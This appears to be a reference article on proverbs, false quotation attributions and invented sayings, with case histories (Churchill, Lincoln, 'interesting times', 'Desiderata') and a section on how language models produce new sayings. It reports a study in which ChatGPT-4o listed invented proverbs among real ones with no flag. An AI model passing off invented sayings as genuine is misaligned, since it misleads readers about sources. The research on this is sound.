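# Invented sayings, false attributions and whether AI models should flag them

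## Proverbs, aphorisms, pastiche and fabricated quotations

A saying is a short, quotable sentence that people offer as wisdom, such as a proverb, an aphorism or a line from a famous book. Many sayings come with an attribution, a claim about who said them or what tradition they come from, and many attributions are wrong. People forget the author or supply a new one, and as they copy a saying they tend to credit someone more famous or an older source. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add a new source of error. A user who asks for a proverb about patience may get a real proverb or a new sentence that sounds just as old, and may pass on either as real.

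Whether a model should tell the user that a saying is new is a question about honesty, and the answer depends on the kind of saying and the words that introduce it. Part of the question predates AI, because human writers have long made up proverbs and attributed invented quotations to the dead.

### What makes a sentence a proverb

A proverb usually means a traditional sentence, shared by a community, with no known author, but each part of that definition is problematic. Archer Taylor, who wrote the classic American study of proverbs in 1931, thought a full definition wasn't worth the effort and settled for "a saying current among the folk", according to *The Wit of One, and the Wisdom of Many*, Wolfgang Mieder's survey of the scholarship.

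A proverb need not be old. In *The Dictionary of Modern Proverbs*, Doyle, Mieder and Shapiro (2012) collected English proverbs for which they could find no use before 1900, and they point out that even the oldest proverb was once new. Anonymity is a matter of degree. Mieder told Kate Müser (2015), in the interview *No pain, no gain*, that a line usually starts as one person's remark, circulates with that person's name, and ends up as a proverb whose author people have forgotten. The German proverb "an axe in the house saves the carpenter" comes from Schiller's play *Wilhelm Tell*. "Speak softly and carry a big stick" is still linked to Theodore Roosevelt, but Mieder counts it as a proverb.

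Most scholars still require a proverb to be in shared use. Mieder made up the sentence "Where there is money, there is crime" from the common pattern "Where there is X, there is Y". It sounds right and states a general truth of sorts, but he calls it only "proverb-like", because other people would have to take it up and use it over a period of time before it became a proverb. The folklorist Bartlett Jere Whiting had given the reason in 1932. He wrote that a proverb should bear signs of age, but that "such signs may be counterfeited by a clever literary man", so scholars should look for the sentence in different places and at different times.

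Stephen Winick argues that a sentence can be a proverb as soon as someone makes it, if it draws its authority from earlier wisdom sayings by repeating them, imitating them or using their typical features. Mieder reports this view but rejects it. The typical features include rhyme and "ascription to the elders", so on Winick's account a false claim of age could help turn a new sentence into a proverb.

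Whichever view is right, anyone who introduces a language model's new saying as an old proverb misinforms the reader. On the majority view, the model can write only a proverb-like sentence, which might become a proverb if enough people repeat it. On Winick's view, the model can write a proverb, but the proverb is new and nobody shares it yet.

### Authored sayings and imitations

Other kinds of saying differ in whether the sentence existed before, who made it, and what the person presenting it claims about its origin.

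| Kind | Did the sentence exist before? | Who made it? | Claim about its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proverb | Yes, in shared use | Usually someone now forgotten | It is common property |
| Aphorism | No, when its author first publishes it | A single author | It is the author's own |
| Quotation | Yes | The person named | That person said or wrote it |
| Misattribution | Yes | Someone other than the person or people named | The wrong person, people or period produced it |
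| Anti-proverb | No, but the proverb it twists did | Whoever made the joke | Usually none |
| Pastiche | No | The imitator | It imitates an author, period or tradition |
| Forgery | No | The forger | It is older, or someone else's, and the forger knows better |
| Pseudepigrapha | No | A later writer, often unknown | A revered figure wrote it |
| Fabricated quotation | No | A person or a machine | A real person said or wrote it |

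The same sentence can move from one category to another. An aphorism becomes a quotation when somebody else repeats it with the author's name, and a pastiche becomes a forgery when somebody knowingly removes the label and passes it off as the real thing. Doyle and colleagues define anti-proverbs as twisted or parodied versions of a recognised proverb, usually for comic effect. Such a joke needs no label as long as the audience knows the original, and it can become a proverb itself. "Absence makes the heart go wander", which they trace to the *Washington Post* in 1908, later passed into general use as a proverb.

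Pseudepigrapha are ancient religious books that circulated under names such as Enoch and Solomon, long after any such person could have written them. The attributions are false, but historians disagree about how far the writers meant to deceive, since a disciple might use a master's name out of reverence. AI models can also attribute text to the wrong person without intending to deceive.

### How a language model comes to write a new saying

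A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the text in a very large collection. To write, the model takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of those steps:

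P(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Here P(t₂ | t₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. The rule gives some probability to sentences that nobody has ever written. Training rewards the model for matching the collection, but, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) points out, that alone does not determine what the model should do with text outside it. In practice, models apply patterns from the collection to new sentences. People do this too. Mieder told Müser that one could invent at least another hundred proverbs by replacing the two nouns in "No pain, no gain". A model trained on thousands of proverbs has learned such frames and many words that could fill them.

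A language model uses the same probabilities to recall a saying as to invent one, and either way the result is a string of ordinary words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely defines a passage as memorised when training has led the model to place unusually high probability on that particular sequence. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "crying over spilt". General knowledge of English would allow "wine", "water" or "juice" as the next word, and only a model that has memorised the idiom will settle on "milk". After an opening such as "a patient gardener", many continuations are plausible and the model chooses among them.

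In a test in Slovene, ChatGPT-4o mixed invented proverbs with real ones. For *The Best Known and Frequently Used Slovene Proverbs According to ChatGPT-4o* (2025), Matej Meterc and Rok Mrvič asked OpenAI's model in June 2024 for four lists of twenty proverbs: the most widespread, the best known, the most common in writing and the most popular. Most of the answers were proverbs that more than 90% of Slovene speakers know. At least three were missing from every corpus the researchers searched, including one of more than 37,000 proverbial expressions going back to 1578. Two of the three were splices. "Work makes a man out of a man" borrows its structure from "Clothes make the man", and "He who works hard, gets far" borrows from "Slowly, one gets far", including a pronoun that makes the new sentence ungrammatical in Slovene. The third, "Don't be afraid of early rising, be afraid of going to bed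 late", has no such error. Longer lists, of up to 300 proverbs, contained more inventions. The model is now old, but when the paper came out in December 2025, Meterc and Mrvič thought the results of newer systems were broadly similar at first glance.

A reader who has only the text cannot tell whether a model composed it or copied it. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) starts from this problem. Finding the same words in an older book does not quite prove copying, because a model could in principle compose a proverb that already exists. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) argues that output alone is weak evidence of memorization, since users can push a model into producing almost any string and a model can answer a sum it has never seen.

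Inside the model, though, recalling a memorised saying does look different from ordinary prediction. Haviv and colleagues gave four models the opening words of 814 English idioms and tracked each prediction layer by layer. The larger GPT-2 model completed 392 of them correctly. In those cases, the early layers moved the right word to the top of the ranking, and the last layers then raised its probability steeply, to above 0.6. For idioms that the models failed to complete, and for ordinary phrases from Wikipedia, the final probability was about 0.2. Simple classifiers using these layer-by-layer patterns distinguished memorised from unmemorised text with 77% to 85% accuracy.

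Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, got much cleaner results from Pythia 1B, a small open model. He gathered 100 passages that the model had memorised, including famous quotes, speeches and Bible verses, and paired each with a similar passage that it had not memorised. The activity of one artificial neuron separated the words of the two groups with 99% accuracy. He then trained detectors on a larger set, and they reached 99.9%, but that figure overstates their accuracy because their training labels came from the activity of a single neuron.

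These models are small by current standards, and the reader never sees the signal. It also shows only whether the model memorised a passage, while the reader wants to know whether the passage is genuine. Slonski's unmemorised passages included speeches that people really gave. A detector of this kind would group a rare but genuine proverb, which appeared once or never in the model's training data, with a line the model had just made up.

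*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes internal signals that track whether a model can recall facts about a given athlete or film. Strengthening or weakening those signals could make the model refuse questions it could otherwise answer, or invent details about entities it did not recognise. But recognising the name Marcus Aurelius is different from recognising a sentence as his, and a familiar name may even remove one reason for the model to decline to answer. A model with a search tool can look a saying up, but it can also write one without doing so.

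### One sentence, five presentations

The following sentence is an example written for this reference, and it is not a proverb:

> A borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor.

Two web searches found no earlier use of the saying about a borrowed lamp, so an earlier use is unlikely but possible. It means roughly that help or advice from someone else still leaves you looking at your own circumstances. It reads like a proverb because it is a short, general statement in the present tense with a household metaphor. The wording doesn't indicate its date, since people have long borrowed lamps from neighbours.

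A writer, human or machine, could present it in any of these ways:

1. **With no source:** A borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor.
2. **In the style of a proverb:** Here is a line in the style of a proverb: a borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor.
3. **As the old proverb says:** As the old proverb says, a borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor.
4. **A Chinese proverb:** "A borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor." (Chinese proverb)
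5. **Marcus Aurelius:** "A borrowed lamp still shows you your own floor." (Marcus Aurelius)

When a saying has no source attached, readers have to infer its origin from the setting. In the middle of an essay, most would take it for the writer's own, but in a list answering a request for well-known proverbs, it is implicitly presented as one. The researchers received the invented Slovene proverbs this way, with no false statement attached to any individual line.

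The phrase "in the style of a proverb" accurately describes a line as an imitation, but a hurried reader may notice only the word "proverb". It also leaves open who wrote the line and when.

The phrase "as the old proverb says" presupposes that the proverb exists, is old and is used by other people. None of this is true of the lamp sentence. The claim is also hard to disprove, because it names no place, language or book for a sceptical reader to check.

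Calling a line "a Chinese proverb" credits it to a particular people and implies that the English is a translation, which makes the attribution harder to check in one respect. A reader who searches for the English wording and finds nothing has learned little, because another translator might have chosen different words, and few English readers can search for the Chinese.

Attributing the lamp sentence to "Marcus Aurelius" makes it a fabricated quotation, because the claim is now about one man, a second-century Roman emperor whose reputation as a philosopher rests on a single book, the *Meditations*. Of the false attributions here, this is the easiest to refute, because a reader could check the whole book, in more than one translation if necessary. It also relies the most on a particular person's authority.

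The sentence is new in all five cases. A flag is a note accompanying a saying that tells the reader it is newly written and has no earlier source. Which of these cases call for a flag, and who should provide it: the model that writes the saying, the company that trains the model, or the person who passes the saying on?

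## How sayings are reassigned to more famous people

Nigel Rees, a British compiler of quotation books, coined the term "Churchillian Drift" for the way famous people get the credit for other people's sayings. In a 2009 *Forbes* article, quoted in A Way with Words' online dictionary entry *Churchillian Drift*, he wrote that the originator of a quotation is "elbowed to one side and replaced by someone more famous". Rees had in mind a lesser-known politician's remark that people come to credit to Churchill or Napoleon, but he thought it happened in every field. People can also credit a saying to an older source, as with the supposed "Chinese curse" about living in interesting times.

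One well-documented example is a joke about grammar that was later credited to Winston Churchill. A pedant objects to a sentence that ends with a preposition, and the writer replies that this is something "up with which I will not put". Zimmer (2004), in *A misattribution no longer to be put up with*, found the joke in the *Wall Street Journal* of 30 September 1942, which had taken it from London's *Strand Magazine*. In that version the writer is an unnamed official. Churchill often contributed to the *Strand*, so Zimmer thinks the magazine would have named him if the story had been his. In March 1948 a news agency reported that a Treasury minister had told the House of Commons that Churchill once scribbled the line on a document. Sir Ernest Gowers repeated the story that year in his guide *Plain Words*, with the caution "it is said". By December the *Wall Street Journal* column that had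 printed the anonymous version was running one in which the Foreign Office corrects a vital wartime speech and Churchill sends back the retort. The wording of the retort had also changed, from "offensive impertinence" to "arrant pedantry".

*You can quote them*, Fred Shapiro's column for Yale's alumni magazine, adds that Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator, could find no attribution to Churchill before 1945. Shapiro, a Yale librarian, co-edited *The Dictionary of Modern Proverbs*.

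### Quotation magnets

In an earlier *You can quote them* column, Shapiro defines his term "quotation magnet" as someone to whom people keep attributing quotations, "regardless of whether there is any truth to the attribution". His leading American example is Mark Twain. When he wrote the column, Google found 263,000 websites that credited Twain with "Golf is a good walk spoiled". The earliest use Shapiro could find was in a Wisconsin newspaper of December 1913, three years after Twain's death, with no author named. Quote Investigator had a variant from 1903, also not credited to Twain. The earliest attribution to Twain that Shapiro found was in *Reader's Digest* in December 1948.

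In *What is Churchillian Drift?*, Geary says that sayings drift towards people who were already good at aphorisms, because readers find it easy to believe that they produced one more. This explains the lines credited to Twain and Churchill better than some of those credited to Abraham Lincoln. In 2017 the Republican National Committee marked Lincoln's birthday with an aphorism about "the life in your years". GBH's *Lincoln Said What?* (2017) points to similar wording in a 1910 laxative advertisement, and dates the link to Lincoln to around 2000. Such lines make Lincoln sound like a cheerful giver of advice, which has little to do with the historical president. So sayings seem to attach to a public image, which may leave out much of the person. For example, Shapiro notes that Twain, after a series of tragedies late in life, wrote things so bitter that people rarely repeat them.

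Magnets also change over time. Before Churchill, Benjamin Disraeli attracted the most stray quotations of any British politician. In 1906, Twain credited him with "lies, damned lies, and statistics". Shapiro had traced that attribution back to 1895. Another researcher, Stephen Goranson, then found several earlier variants, none linked to Disraeli. Two from 1891 name Charles Wentworth Dilke, a politician few people now remember, and Goranson considers him a good candidate for the originator. If he is right, the case fits Rees's definition exactly, and Twain helped spread the misattribution.

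### How a famous name becomes attached

A saying's attribution usually starts to drift when somebody copies the saying without its source. The Wisconsin newspaper reported that golf "has been defined as a good walk spoiled" and left out who had defined it that way. The sentence is accurate, but a reader who wants to repeat the joke has no author to credit.

When a saying has no named author, someone eventually supplies one, often by guessing. Soren Geiger, who worked on the publication of Churchill's papers at Hillsdale College, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that people quickly believe Churchill said anything "witty or edgy". O'Toole's book *Hemingway Didn't Say That* (2017) describes ten mechanisms of misattribution, and some of them involve no guessing. In what he calls textual proximity, a famous person gets the credit because their name or picture appeared near the words, as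 Qatar Tribune's *That Wasn't Twain* explains. Book Marketing Buzz Blog (2018) quotes his account of attributions that move between people with similar names. In "ventriloquy", which TeleRead (2017) describes, an observer condenses a famous person's ideas into a new sentence, and other people later mistake it for the person's own words. A pastiche can be misattributed in much the same way once it has lost its label.

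O'Toole warns that deliberate forgery is hard to prove, and he blames most of the errors covered in his book on "multifarious accidents". A former staff member of the Lincoln presidential library reached a similar view after receiving probably hundreds of requests to authenticate Lincoln's words. Civil War Monitor's *Misquoting Honest Abe* says that most people who spread false lines do so unwittingly.

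Gowers wrote "it is said", but people who repeat an anecdote tend to leave such words out, so the next person to copy it can't tell that the name was a guess. Reference books also "tend to borrow wholesale from one another", according to Yale Alumni Magazine. If five dictionaries of quotations copy the same guess, a reader may mistake them for independent sources.

A famous name helps a saying spread. O'Toole told MPR News, in *'Hemingway didn't say that' (and neither did Twain or Kafka)* (2017), that when a quotation comes with Twain's name, "people are prepared to laugh at it". Shapiro told the Yale Daily News, in *Some books are to be tasted, others to be swallowed*, that people want quotations to come from great geniuses, although most come from very ordinary people. People will tend to pass on the version of a saying that has a famous name, and the anonymous version will become harder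 to find. This can happen even if nobody prefers a false attribution to a true one.

### The arithmetic of copying

A simple model shows how quickly a source line can disappear. Its numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that people copy a saying in a chain, each from the one before, and that each copier keeps the source line with probability 0.9. The probability that the line survives n copies is then:

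P(source survives n copies) = 0.9ⁿ

If a saying is copied from one person to the next and each copier has a 90% chance of including the source, about 35% of chains still have the source after 10 copies and about 12% after 20. Most chains have lost it by the seventh copy. For half the chains to keep it through 20 copies, each copier would have to include it nearly 97% of the time.

The model leaves out corrections, in which someone looks up an unsourced saying and restores the author's name. If this happened in one of every fifty copies made from an unsourced version, the share of chains with a source would settle at about 17% instead of falling towards zero. But a correction can be wrong too. In a famous anecdote, Nancy Astor tells Churchill that if she were his wife she would poison his coffee, and he replies that if he were her husband he would drink it. Langworth, in *Churchillian (or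 Yogi Berra) Drift*, rejects the attribution and thinks the retort most likely came from Churchill's friend F. E. Smith. But Shapiro cites a version from an 1899 Colorado newspaper, in which a fussy woman objects to a man's cigar, so Smith may have used the joke, but it was probably already old.

The model also weights every copy equally, but in practice a few copiers reach far more people than the rest, and one popular book or magazine can outweigh thousands of careful private copies. *Reader's Digest* credited Twain with a joke about his troubles in 1934 and one about his schooling in 1946, before it gave him the golf joke. The 1934 and 1946 jokes were both older and had circulated without Twain's name. Shapiro cites a 1910 newspaper version of the first, and Quote Investigator found an 1894 version of the second. The publisher Bennett Cerf credited Twain with a joke about New England weather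 in his 1944 collection *Try and Stop Me*, ten years after the *Washington Post* had printed a similar joke about Washington without naming an author.

The versions of a saying also spread at different rates. Suppose 99 copies have no name and one has Twain's. In each round, one new copy replaces each nameless copy, and two replace each Twain copy. After seven rounds, 128 copies have Twain's name and 99 still have none. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a single wrong guess could overtake the accurate version even if nobody lost or changed anything after that.

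### How researchers trace a saying

Quotation researchers take the version in circulation and search large collections of dated text for the earliest appearance of its distinctive words. In Harvard Magazine's *Yale expert Fred Shapiro's pick of choice Harvard quotations* (2011), Shapiro said he had been lucky to compile his *Yale Book of Quotations* when archives such as Google Books and ProQuest Historical Newspapers were becoming searchable. Zwicky (2017), in *No, they didn't say that*, describes the paradox that led O'Toole to start Quote Investigator in 2010: the internet is mainly responsible for spreading fake quotations, but it also makes them easier to check.

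Search results need checking, so O'Toole's notes record whether he confirmed a citation in a scan, on microfilm or on paper. He then puts the citations in date order and traces how the wording and the name attached to it change. The gap between when the words first appear and when they are first credited to the famous person is often the best evidence of drift. For the golf joke, that gap is at least 35 years.

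Findings about a saying's origin are always provisional. People also credit Lincoln with "Folks are usually about as happy as they make up their minds to be." O'Toole first found the attribution in a 1921 version of an essay by Frank Crane, then in a 1914 newspaper piece, also by Crane. In an email to fellow researchers, he called the 1914 piece "the earliest I've found so far" (O'Toole, 2012, in *Quote*). Lincoln had been dead for almost half a century by 1914, which makes the attribution doubtful, but an older newspaper could still turn up.

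No search can prove that someone never said something. People say a great deal that nobody writes down, and some of what they write is lost or has never been digitised. A search can also miss a remark that survives in different words. Researchers can properly report only that they have found no earlier source.

How much such a result should count depends on how well the person's words survive. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the person said the line, and r the probability that the search would have found it if they had. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes:

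P(said it | nothing found) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

With made-up numbers, if the odds start even (p = 0.5) and r is 0.9, as it might be for someone whose papers fill an archive, an empty search lowers the probability to about 9%. If r is 0.3, the probability falls only to 41%. Lincoln is an awkward case because people wrote down many of his words but, as *Misquoting Honest Abe* points out, not quite enough to make quotations attributed to him easy to check.

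A saying invented by a language model would be even harder to trace. Newspaper archives don't include private chats, so the earliest record a researcher could find would be the first public post, and whoever posted the saying might already have attributed it to someone. Finding no earlier record would not prove that the saying was invented, because a genuine proverb that nobody had written down would give the same result.

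### The fascists of the future

On 7 August 2018, Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, tweeted a picture of Churchill with the words "The fascists of the future will call themselves anti-fascists," and added, "Some insights are timeless." In the PolitiFact article *Greg Abbott tweets bogus Winston Churchill quotation about anti-fascists*, Selby (2018) traced the picture to 9gag, a website for jokes and memes, where readers had been commenting on it since July 2017.

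The idea was more than eighty years old. Quote Investigator (2017) found it under several names, most often that of Huey Long, a populist politician from Louisiana:

| Date | Where it appeared | Who got the credit |
|---|---|---|
| February 1936 | *Cincinnati Enquirer* | Huey Long, who had died in September 1935 |
| June 1937 | A newspaper in Provo, Utah | Bruce Bliven, editor of the *New Republic* |
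| November 1938 | *Baltimore Sun* | H. L. Mencken, who gave it as his own belief |
| March 1939 | *LIFE* | Long |
| December 1943 | *New York Post* | Long, in conversation with his press agent |
| February 1944 | *New Republic* | Long, in a 1933 interview with the novelist Robert Cantwell |
| November 2008 | An internet discussion group | Churchill |

The story gained details over time. The 1936 article gave no occasion for Long's remark, but by 1944 the story included a year and a named witness, Cantwell. When the historian Arthur Schlesinger asked him about it in 1951, Cantwell replied that Long had not said it to him, though it was "not basically opposed" to what Long did say. Quote Investigator doesn't know whether Long ever made the remark, and describes its article as a "snapshot of current incomplete knowledge". The earliest known date had already changed once. The *Yale Book of Quotations*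 had a citation for Long from 1944, and O'Toole (2017), in *Saying*, traced the line back to 1936.

Most of the early versions are predictions about the United States. The sentence in the tweet mentions no country, which probably made it easier to attribute to a British prime minister. It also suited Churchill's politics. David Freeman of the International Churchill Society (2018) called the mistake "not especially egregious", because Churchill had criticised both extremes. In a 1937 article, Churchill compared communism and fascism to the North and South Poles, which are at opposite ends of the earth but would be hard to tell apart if you woke up at one of them.

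The evidence that Churchill didn't coin the phrase is about as strong as such evidence gets. The historian Richard Langworth told HuffPost that it does not appear in a scan of Churchill's 15 million published words. Timothy Riley, the chief curator of the National Churchill Museum, knew of no contemporary who recalled it, but he told PolitiFact that whether Churchill said it in conversation was "unknowable". PolitiFact still rated Abbott's claim false, while Quote Investigator called the link to Churchill "spurious". Quote Investigator's verdict is easier to defend, because a link is spurious if nobody ever had a good reason to make it, and the earliest attribution to Churchill that the site cites dates from 43 years after his death.

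O'Toole had posted a correction in 2012 and again in March 2017, before the tweet. *Quotation in the news* (O'Toole, 2018) pointed this out three days after the tweet. But the correction and the picture were on different websites, with nothing to connect them. The correction reached Abbott's readers only after journalists and other Twitter users had objected.

Abbott deleted the tweet that morning. He told reporters that it was irrelevant who had said the line, that he had not wanted to be accused of plagiarism, and that if nobody else had said it they could "attribute the quote to me because it's what I believe in". He had a point, because a prediction about fascists is equally accurate whoever made it, and giving credit is normally honest. But if the name had not mattered, he could have posted the line without it. The picture was headed "Churchill on the left wing", and Abbott had presented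 the line as a timeless insight.

### A line from Lincoln on a souvenir locket

Nobody knows who first attributed the line in the Abbott case to Churchill, but the inventor of a false Lincoln quotation in Disney's 1960 film *Pollyanna* is known by name. The film's heroine owns a locket with an inscription that she believes to be Lincoln's. A minister reads it aloud, "When you look for the bad in mankind, expecting to find it ..." and remarks that he has never heard it before.

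Becky Cline, director of the Walt Disney Archives, writes in *Glad Tidings* that David Swift, the film's writer and director, made up the line. To publicise the film, Disney then sold thousands of replica lockets with the quotation inside, attributed to "Abe Lincoln". Swift found one in a gift shop while on holiday with his family and telephoned the studio to have the lockets recalled. The studio recovered all but about 800. Cline was well placed to know the story, but she tells it half a century later and cites no document from the time.

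Swift based the film on Eleanor Porter's 1913 novel, which contains the sentence "When you look for the bad, expecting it, you will get it", as quoted in Literary Ladies Guide's *Optimistic Quotes from Pollyanna*. Swift seems to have reworked Porter's sentence and attributed it to Lincoln. If so, the saying originated with Porter, but the credit went to Lincoln, who died 48 years before her novel came out.

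In the film, the attribution was part of a story. The same words and name then appeared on a locket for sale, and a buyer who had not seen the film would have had no reason to doubt them. Swift and the people who made the lockets may not have meant to deceive anyone. Swift wrote a line of dialogue, and somebody at the studio apparently took it for a real quotation.

The line kept circulating after the recall. Quotewise's *Those who look for the bad in people will surely find it* attributes that shorter wording to Lincoln without a source. Norton's *Unproven Quotations Attributed to Abraham Lincoln* lists the line among sayings that nobody has been able to verify. People who try to correct false attributions can also confuse one saying with another. GBH's commentary on false Lincoln quotations blames the film for a different line, about people being as happy as they make up their minds to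 be, although O'Toole had found that it was already credited to Lincoln in 1914. Because the wording has changed, someone who searches for Quotewise's exact sentence could easily miss both the film and the novel.

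## How modern texts come to pass as ancient

Researchers could compare the lines credited to Churchill and Lincoln with records of what the two men said and wrote. A saying credited to the Chinese, or to the seventeenth century, is harder to check because no comparable set of records covers a whole people or century. Suppose, for illustration, that a saying has a 50% chance of being genuine, and that a search would find the source of a genuine saying only one time in ten. A search that finds nothing then lowers the probability that the saying is genuine to about 47%.

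An empty search also counts for more when the saying is supposed to be common. A remark that somebody in China once made could easily leave no trace, but Chinese speakers should recognise a curse that everybody in China knew, and it should appear in dictionaries.

A six-word saying also seldom contains the clues that can date a longer text, such as a modern word or a mention of a train before railways existed.

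### "May you live in interesting times"

English speakers know "May you live in interesting times" as "the Chinese curse". It is ironic, since interesting times are usually times of trouble. The earliest known report of it as a curse appeared in the *Yorkshire Post* on 21 March 1936. Sir Austen Chamberlain, a former British foreign secretary, had been telling a meeting in Birmingham about the damage Germany had done by breaking the Locarno treaty. He said a diplomat who had served in China had told him of the curse "not so long ago". O'Toole announced the find in December 2015. Grammarphobia's *May you live in interesting times* (2012) had reported no printed example from before April 1939.

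In the 1939 source, Frederic Coudert, toastmaster at a banquet of the American Society of International Law, said he had written to Chamberlain in 1936 and ended with a banal remark about living in an interesting world. Chamberlain had replied with the curse. Coudert told the story again in May 1939, but this time the curse was to live in an "interesting age", and he said Chamberlain had learned of it "many years ago". Quote Investigator prefers the newspaper report of the speech as more direct evidence, in an article on the saying that The Beagle (2020), an Australian local paper, reprinted in full.

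The article also lists later uses. Davin (2019) adds one from April 1950, in a story that the British writer Eric Frank Russell published under a pen name in a science fiction magazine. Davin took it for the earliest known use, although O'Toole had posted about the 1936 speech four years earlier.

| Date | Who used it | How they described it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1936 | Austen Chamberlain | "a Chinese curse" that a diplomat had told him about |
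| April 1939 | Coudert, recalling Chamberlain's letter | "an old Chinese curse" |
| May 1939 | Coudert again | "one of the principal Chinese curses" |
| August 1944 | D. W. Brogan, a British academic | A "formidable" Chinese imprecation, "I have been told" |
| April 1950 | Eric Frank Russell | An "ancient curse" that the Chinese had used "for centuries" |
| December 1957 | Albert Camus | The prayer of an Oriental sage, who asked to be spared such an era |
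| June 1966 | Robert F. Kennedy | "a Chinese curse" |
| December 1969 | A San Diego newspaper columnist | "the ancient Chinese curse" |

Within fourteen years, the curse went from being quoted with no stated age to being described as centuries old, though nobody had produced any new evidence. Chamberlain and Brogan both made clear that they were repeating what someone had told them, but Kennedy, speaking in Cape Town, stated as fact that there was such a curse. The wording also varied. In 1995 *Time* magazine complained that people often misquoted the curse and gave it as "May you live in exciting times".

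No one knows where the diplomat got the curse. Quote Investigator conjectures that it may have begun with Austen's father, the politician Joseph Chamberlain, who told an audience in January 1898 that "we are living in most interesting times" and used a similar phrase in 1901. Austen may have picked up the phrase at home and used it in conversation with the diplomat. The two men could then have arrived at the curse by combining the phrase with a real Chinese maxim that the diplomat may have known. The maxim, that it is better to be a dog in peacetime than a human in wartime, appears in two stories in a collection published in Suzhou in 1627.

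The evidence for this is thin. Any politician might call the times interesting, and Joseph Chamberlain mentioned neither China nor a curse. Hughe Knatchbull-Hugessen, a British ambassador to China, also wrote in his memoir that a friend told him of the curse before he left for China in 1936. This shows that the story was going round that year, but the friend could have got it from Austen Chamberlain.

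So the true origin was already missing when the saying first appeared in print. Nobody knows who made it up, nothing suggests that anyone meant to deceive, and there is no author's notice to look for. The only caution was the phrase "told me", which later speakers dropped. Phrase Finder's *May you live in interesting times* points out that Chamberlain did not speak Chinese and never visited China, so he was in no position to check. (It also dates the "interesting times" wording to after the Second World War, which the 1936 report disproves.)

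*The Yale Book of Quotations* reports that "no authentic Chinese saying to this effect has ever been found". This is strong evidence against Coudert's claim that the saying was one of the principal curses in China, though it would mean little if the claim were only that the diplomat had overheard one man's insult.

### "Desiderata"

"Desiderata" is a prose poem of advice that begins "Go placidly amid the noise and the haste". Many copies carry a line stating that it was found in Old Saint Paul's Church, Baltimore, and dates from 1692. But Max Ehrmann, a lawyer and poet in Terre Haute, Indiana, wrote it in the 1920s and registered the copyright on 3 January 1927. Its later history is unusually well documented because the publisher Robert Bell, who had bought the copyright, sued a magazine for printing the poem. To decide the case, the federal judge had to reconstruct how the copies had spread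 (Flaum, 1975, *Bell v. Combined Registry Company*).

Ehrmann sent the poem to friends as a Christmas greeting in December 1933. In July 1942 Merrill Moore, a psychiatrist serving in the US Army, wrote to tell him that he used it with patients and must have given away a thousand copies. A patient had given Moore his first copy years earlier, "with no name attached". At least one copy had therefore lost Ehrmann's name while he was alive, within about fifteen years of the copyright. Moore had since learned who wrote it, and a typed copy among his papers has Ehrmann's name under the title. In November 1942 Ehrmann gave him permission to make more copies for soldiers.

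The false date came from a letterhead. The Reverend Frederick Kates came across the poem while he was dean of a cathedral in Spokane. On 1 June 1956 he became rector of Old St. Paul's, whose parish dates from 1692. Flaum found that in Lent of 1959 or 1960, Kates gave about 200 members of his congregation copies of the poem on sheets headed "Old St. Paul's Church, Baltimore A.D. 1692."

Other accounts put the handout earlier. Ralph Reppert's *The Baltimore Prayer was written in 1927, not 1692* (1968), an article from a Baltimore newspaper's magazine, gives 1956 as the probable year, and Old St. Paul's Church's *Desiderata and Old St. Paul's* places it in Lent in the mid-1950s. Kates arrived after Lent 1956, so the handout cannot date from then.

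The heading on the sheet correctly gave the church's name and founding year, and parishioners would have understood it. Somebody outside the church seems to have copied the sheet and mistaken the heading for the poem's source and date. Reppert suspects that a parishioner had the poem reproduced and that the printer added the misleading line, but he admits this is conjecture. Whoever wrote "found in" also falsely implied that the poem had been discovered there.

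Kates, a clergyman, had no wish to hide the author, since his own anthology, first published in 1957, credited Ehrmann. The wrong date also reached the public through him, but on a loose sheet.

The wrong date spread further. When the politician Adlai Stevenson died in 1965, a copy of the poem with the church's name on it lay by his bed. He had planned to use the poem on his Christmas cards, and according to *Desiderata History* he credited it to an unknown author of the seventeenth century. In January 1966 the Methodist magazine *Together* put the poem on its cover, on parchment, with the line about 1692. Other copies without an author's name acquired different origins. The publisher of a periodical called *Equinox* said he had come across the poem in India and described its author as unknown.

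Readers could have caught the error from the text alone. An authority on early English literature told Reppert's newspaper that neither the words nor the composition belonged to the seventeenth century. The rector at the time objected that nobody could have found anything in the church in 1692, because the parish did not put up its first building, a log church, until the following year. In 1968 the church was receiving about six enquiries a week and answering them with a form letter. Its website still describes copies without the false line as rare.

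After Ehrmann's death, the mistake led to a theory, since abandoned, that he had taken credit for a genuine seventeenth-century poem, according to his entry in DePauw University's online archive. His copyright also failed, for a related reason. American law at the time required a copyright notice on the published copies themselves. Flaum inferred that the soldiers' copies had none, and ruled that the poem had entered the public domain during the war. An appeals court agreed in 1976. Ehrmann's name was in the copyright register and, from 1948, on a book of his poems that his widow published, but someone who had only a loose sheet would have seen neither.

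### Chief Seattle's speech about the earth

Seattle, who died in 1866, was a leader of the Duwamish and Suquamish peoples of Puget Sound, on the north-west coast of the United States. The speech that made him famous in the late twentieth century includes the question of how anyone can buy or sell the sky, and the line "the earth does not belong to man, man belongs to the earth". According to the Museum of History and Industry in Seattle, the screenwriter Ted Perry wrote the speech in the winter of 1971–72 for *Home*, an ecology film by the Southern Baptist Convention's Radio and Television Commission.

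Perry worked from an older text that is itself doubtful. On 29 October 1887 a Seattle newspaper published a speech that Henry Smith, a doctor and amateur poet, said he had heard Chief Seattle give to the territory's governor in the 1850s. Crowley (1999), in *Chief Seattle's Speech*, notes that there is no earlier written trace of it and that Smith admitted his notes were incomplete. Seattle spoke no English, and Abruzzi (1999), in *The Real Chief Seattle Was Not a Spiritual Ecologist*, thinks it unlikely that Chinook Jargon, a trading language of about 300 words, could have conveyed lines such as the one about the sky weeping "tears of compassion".

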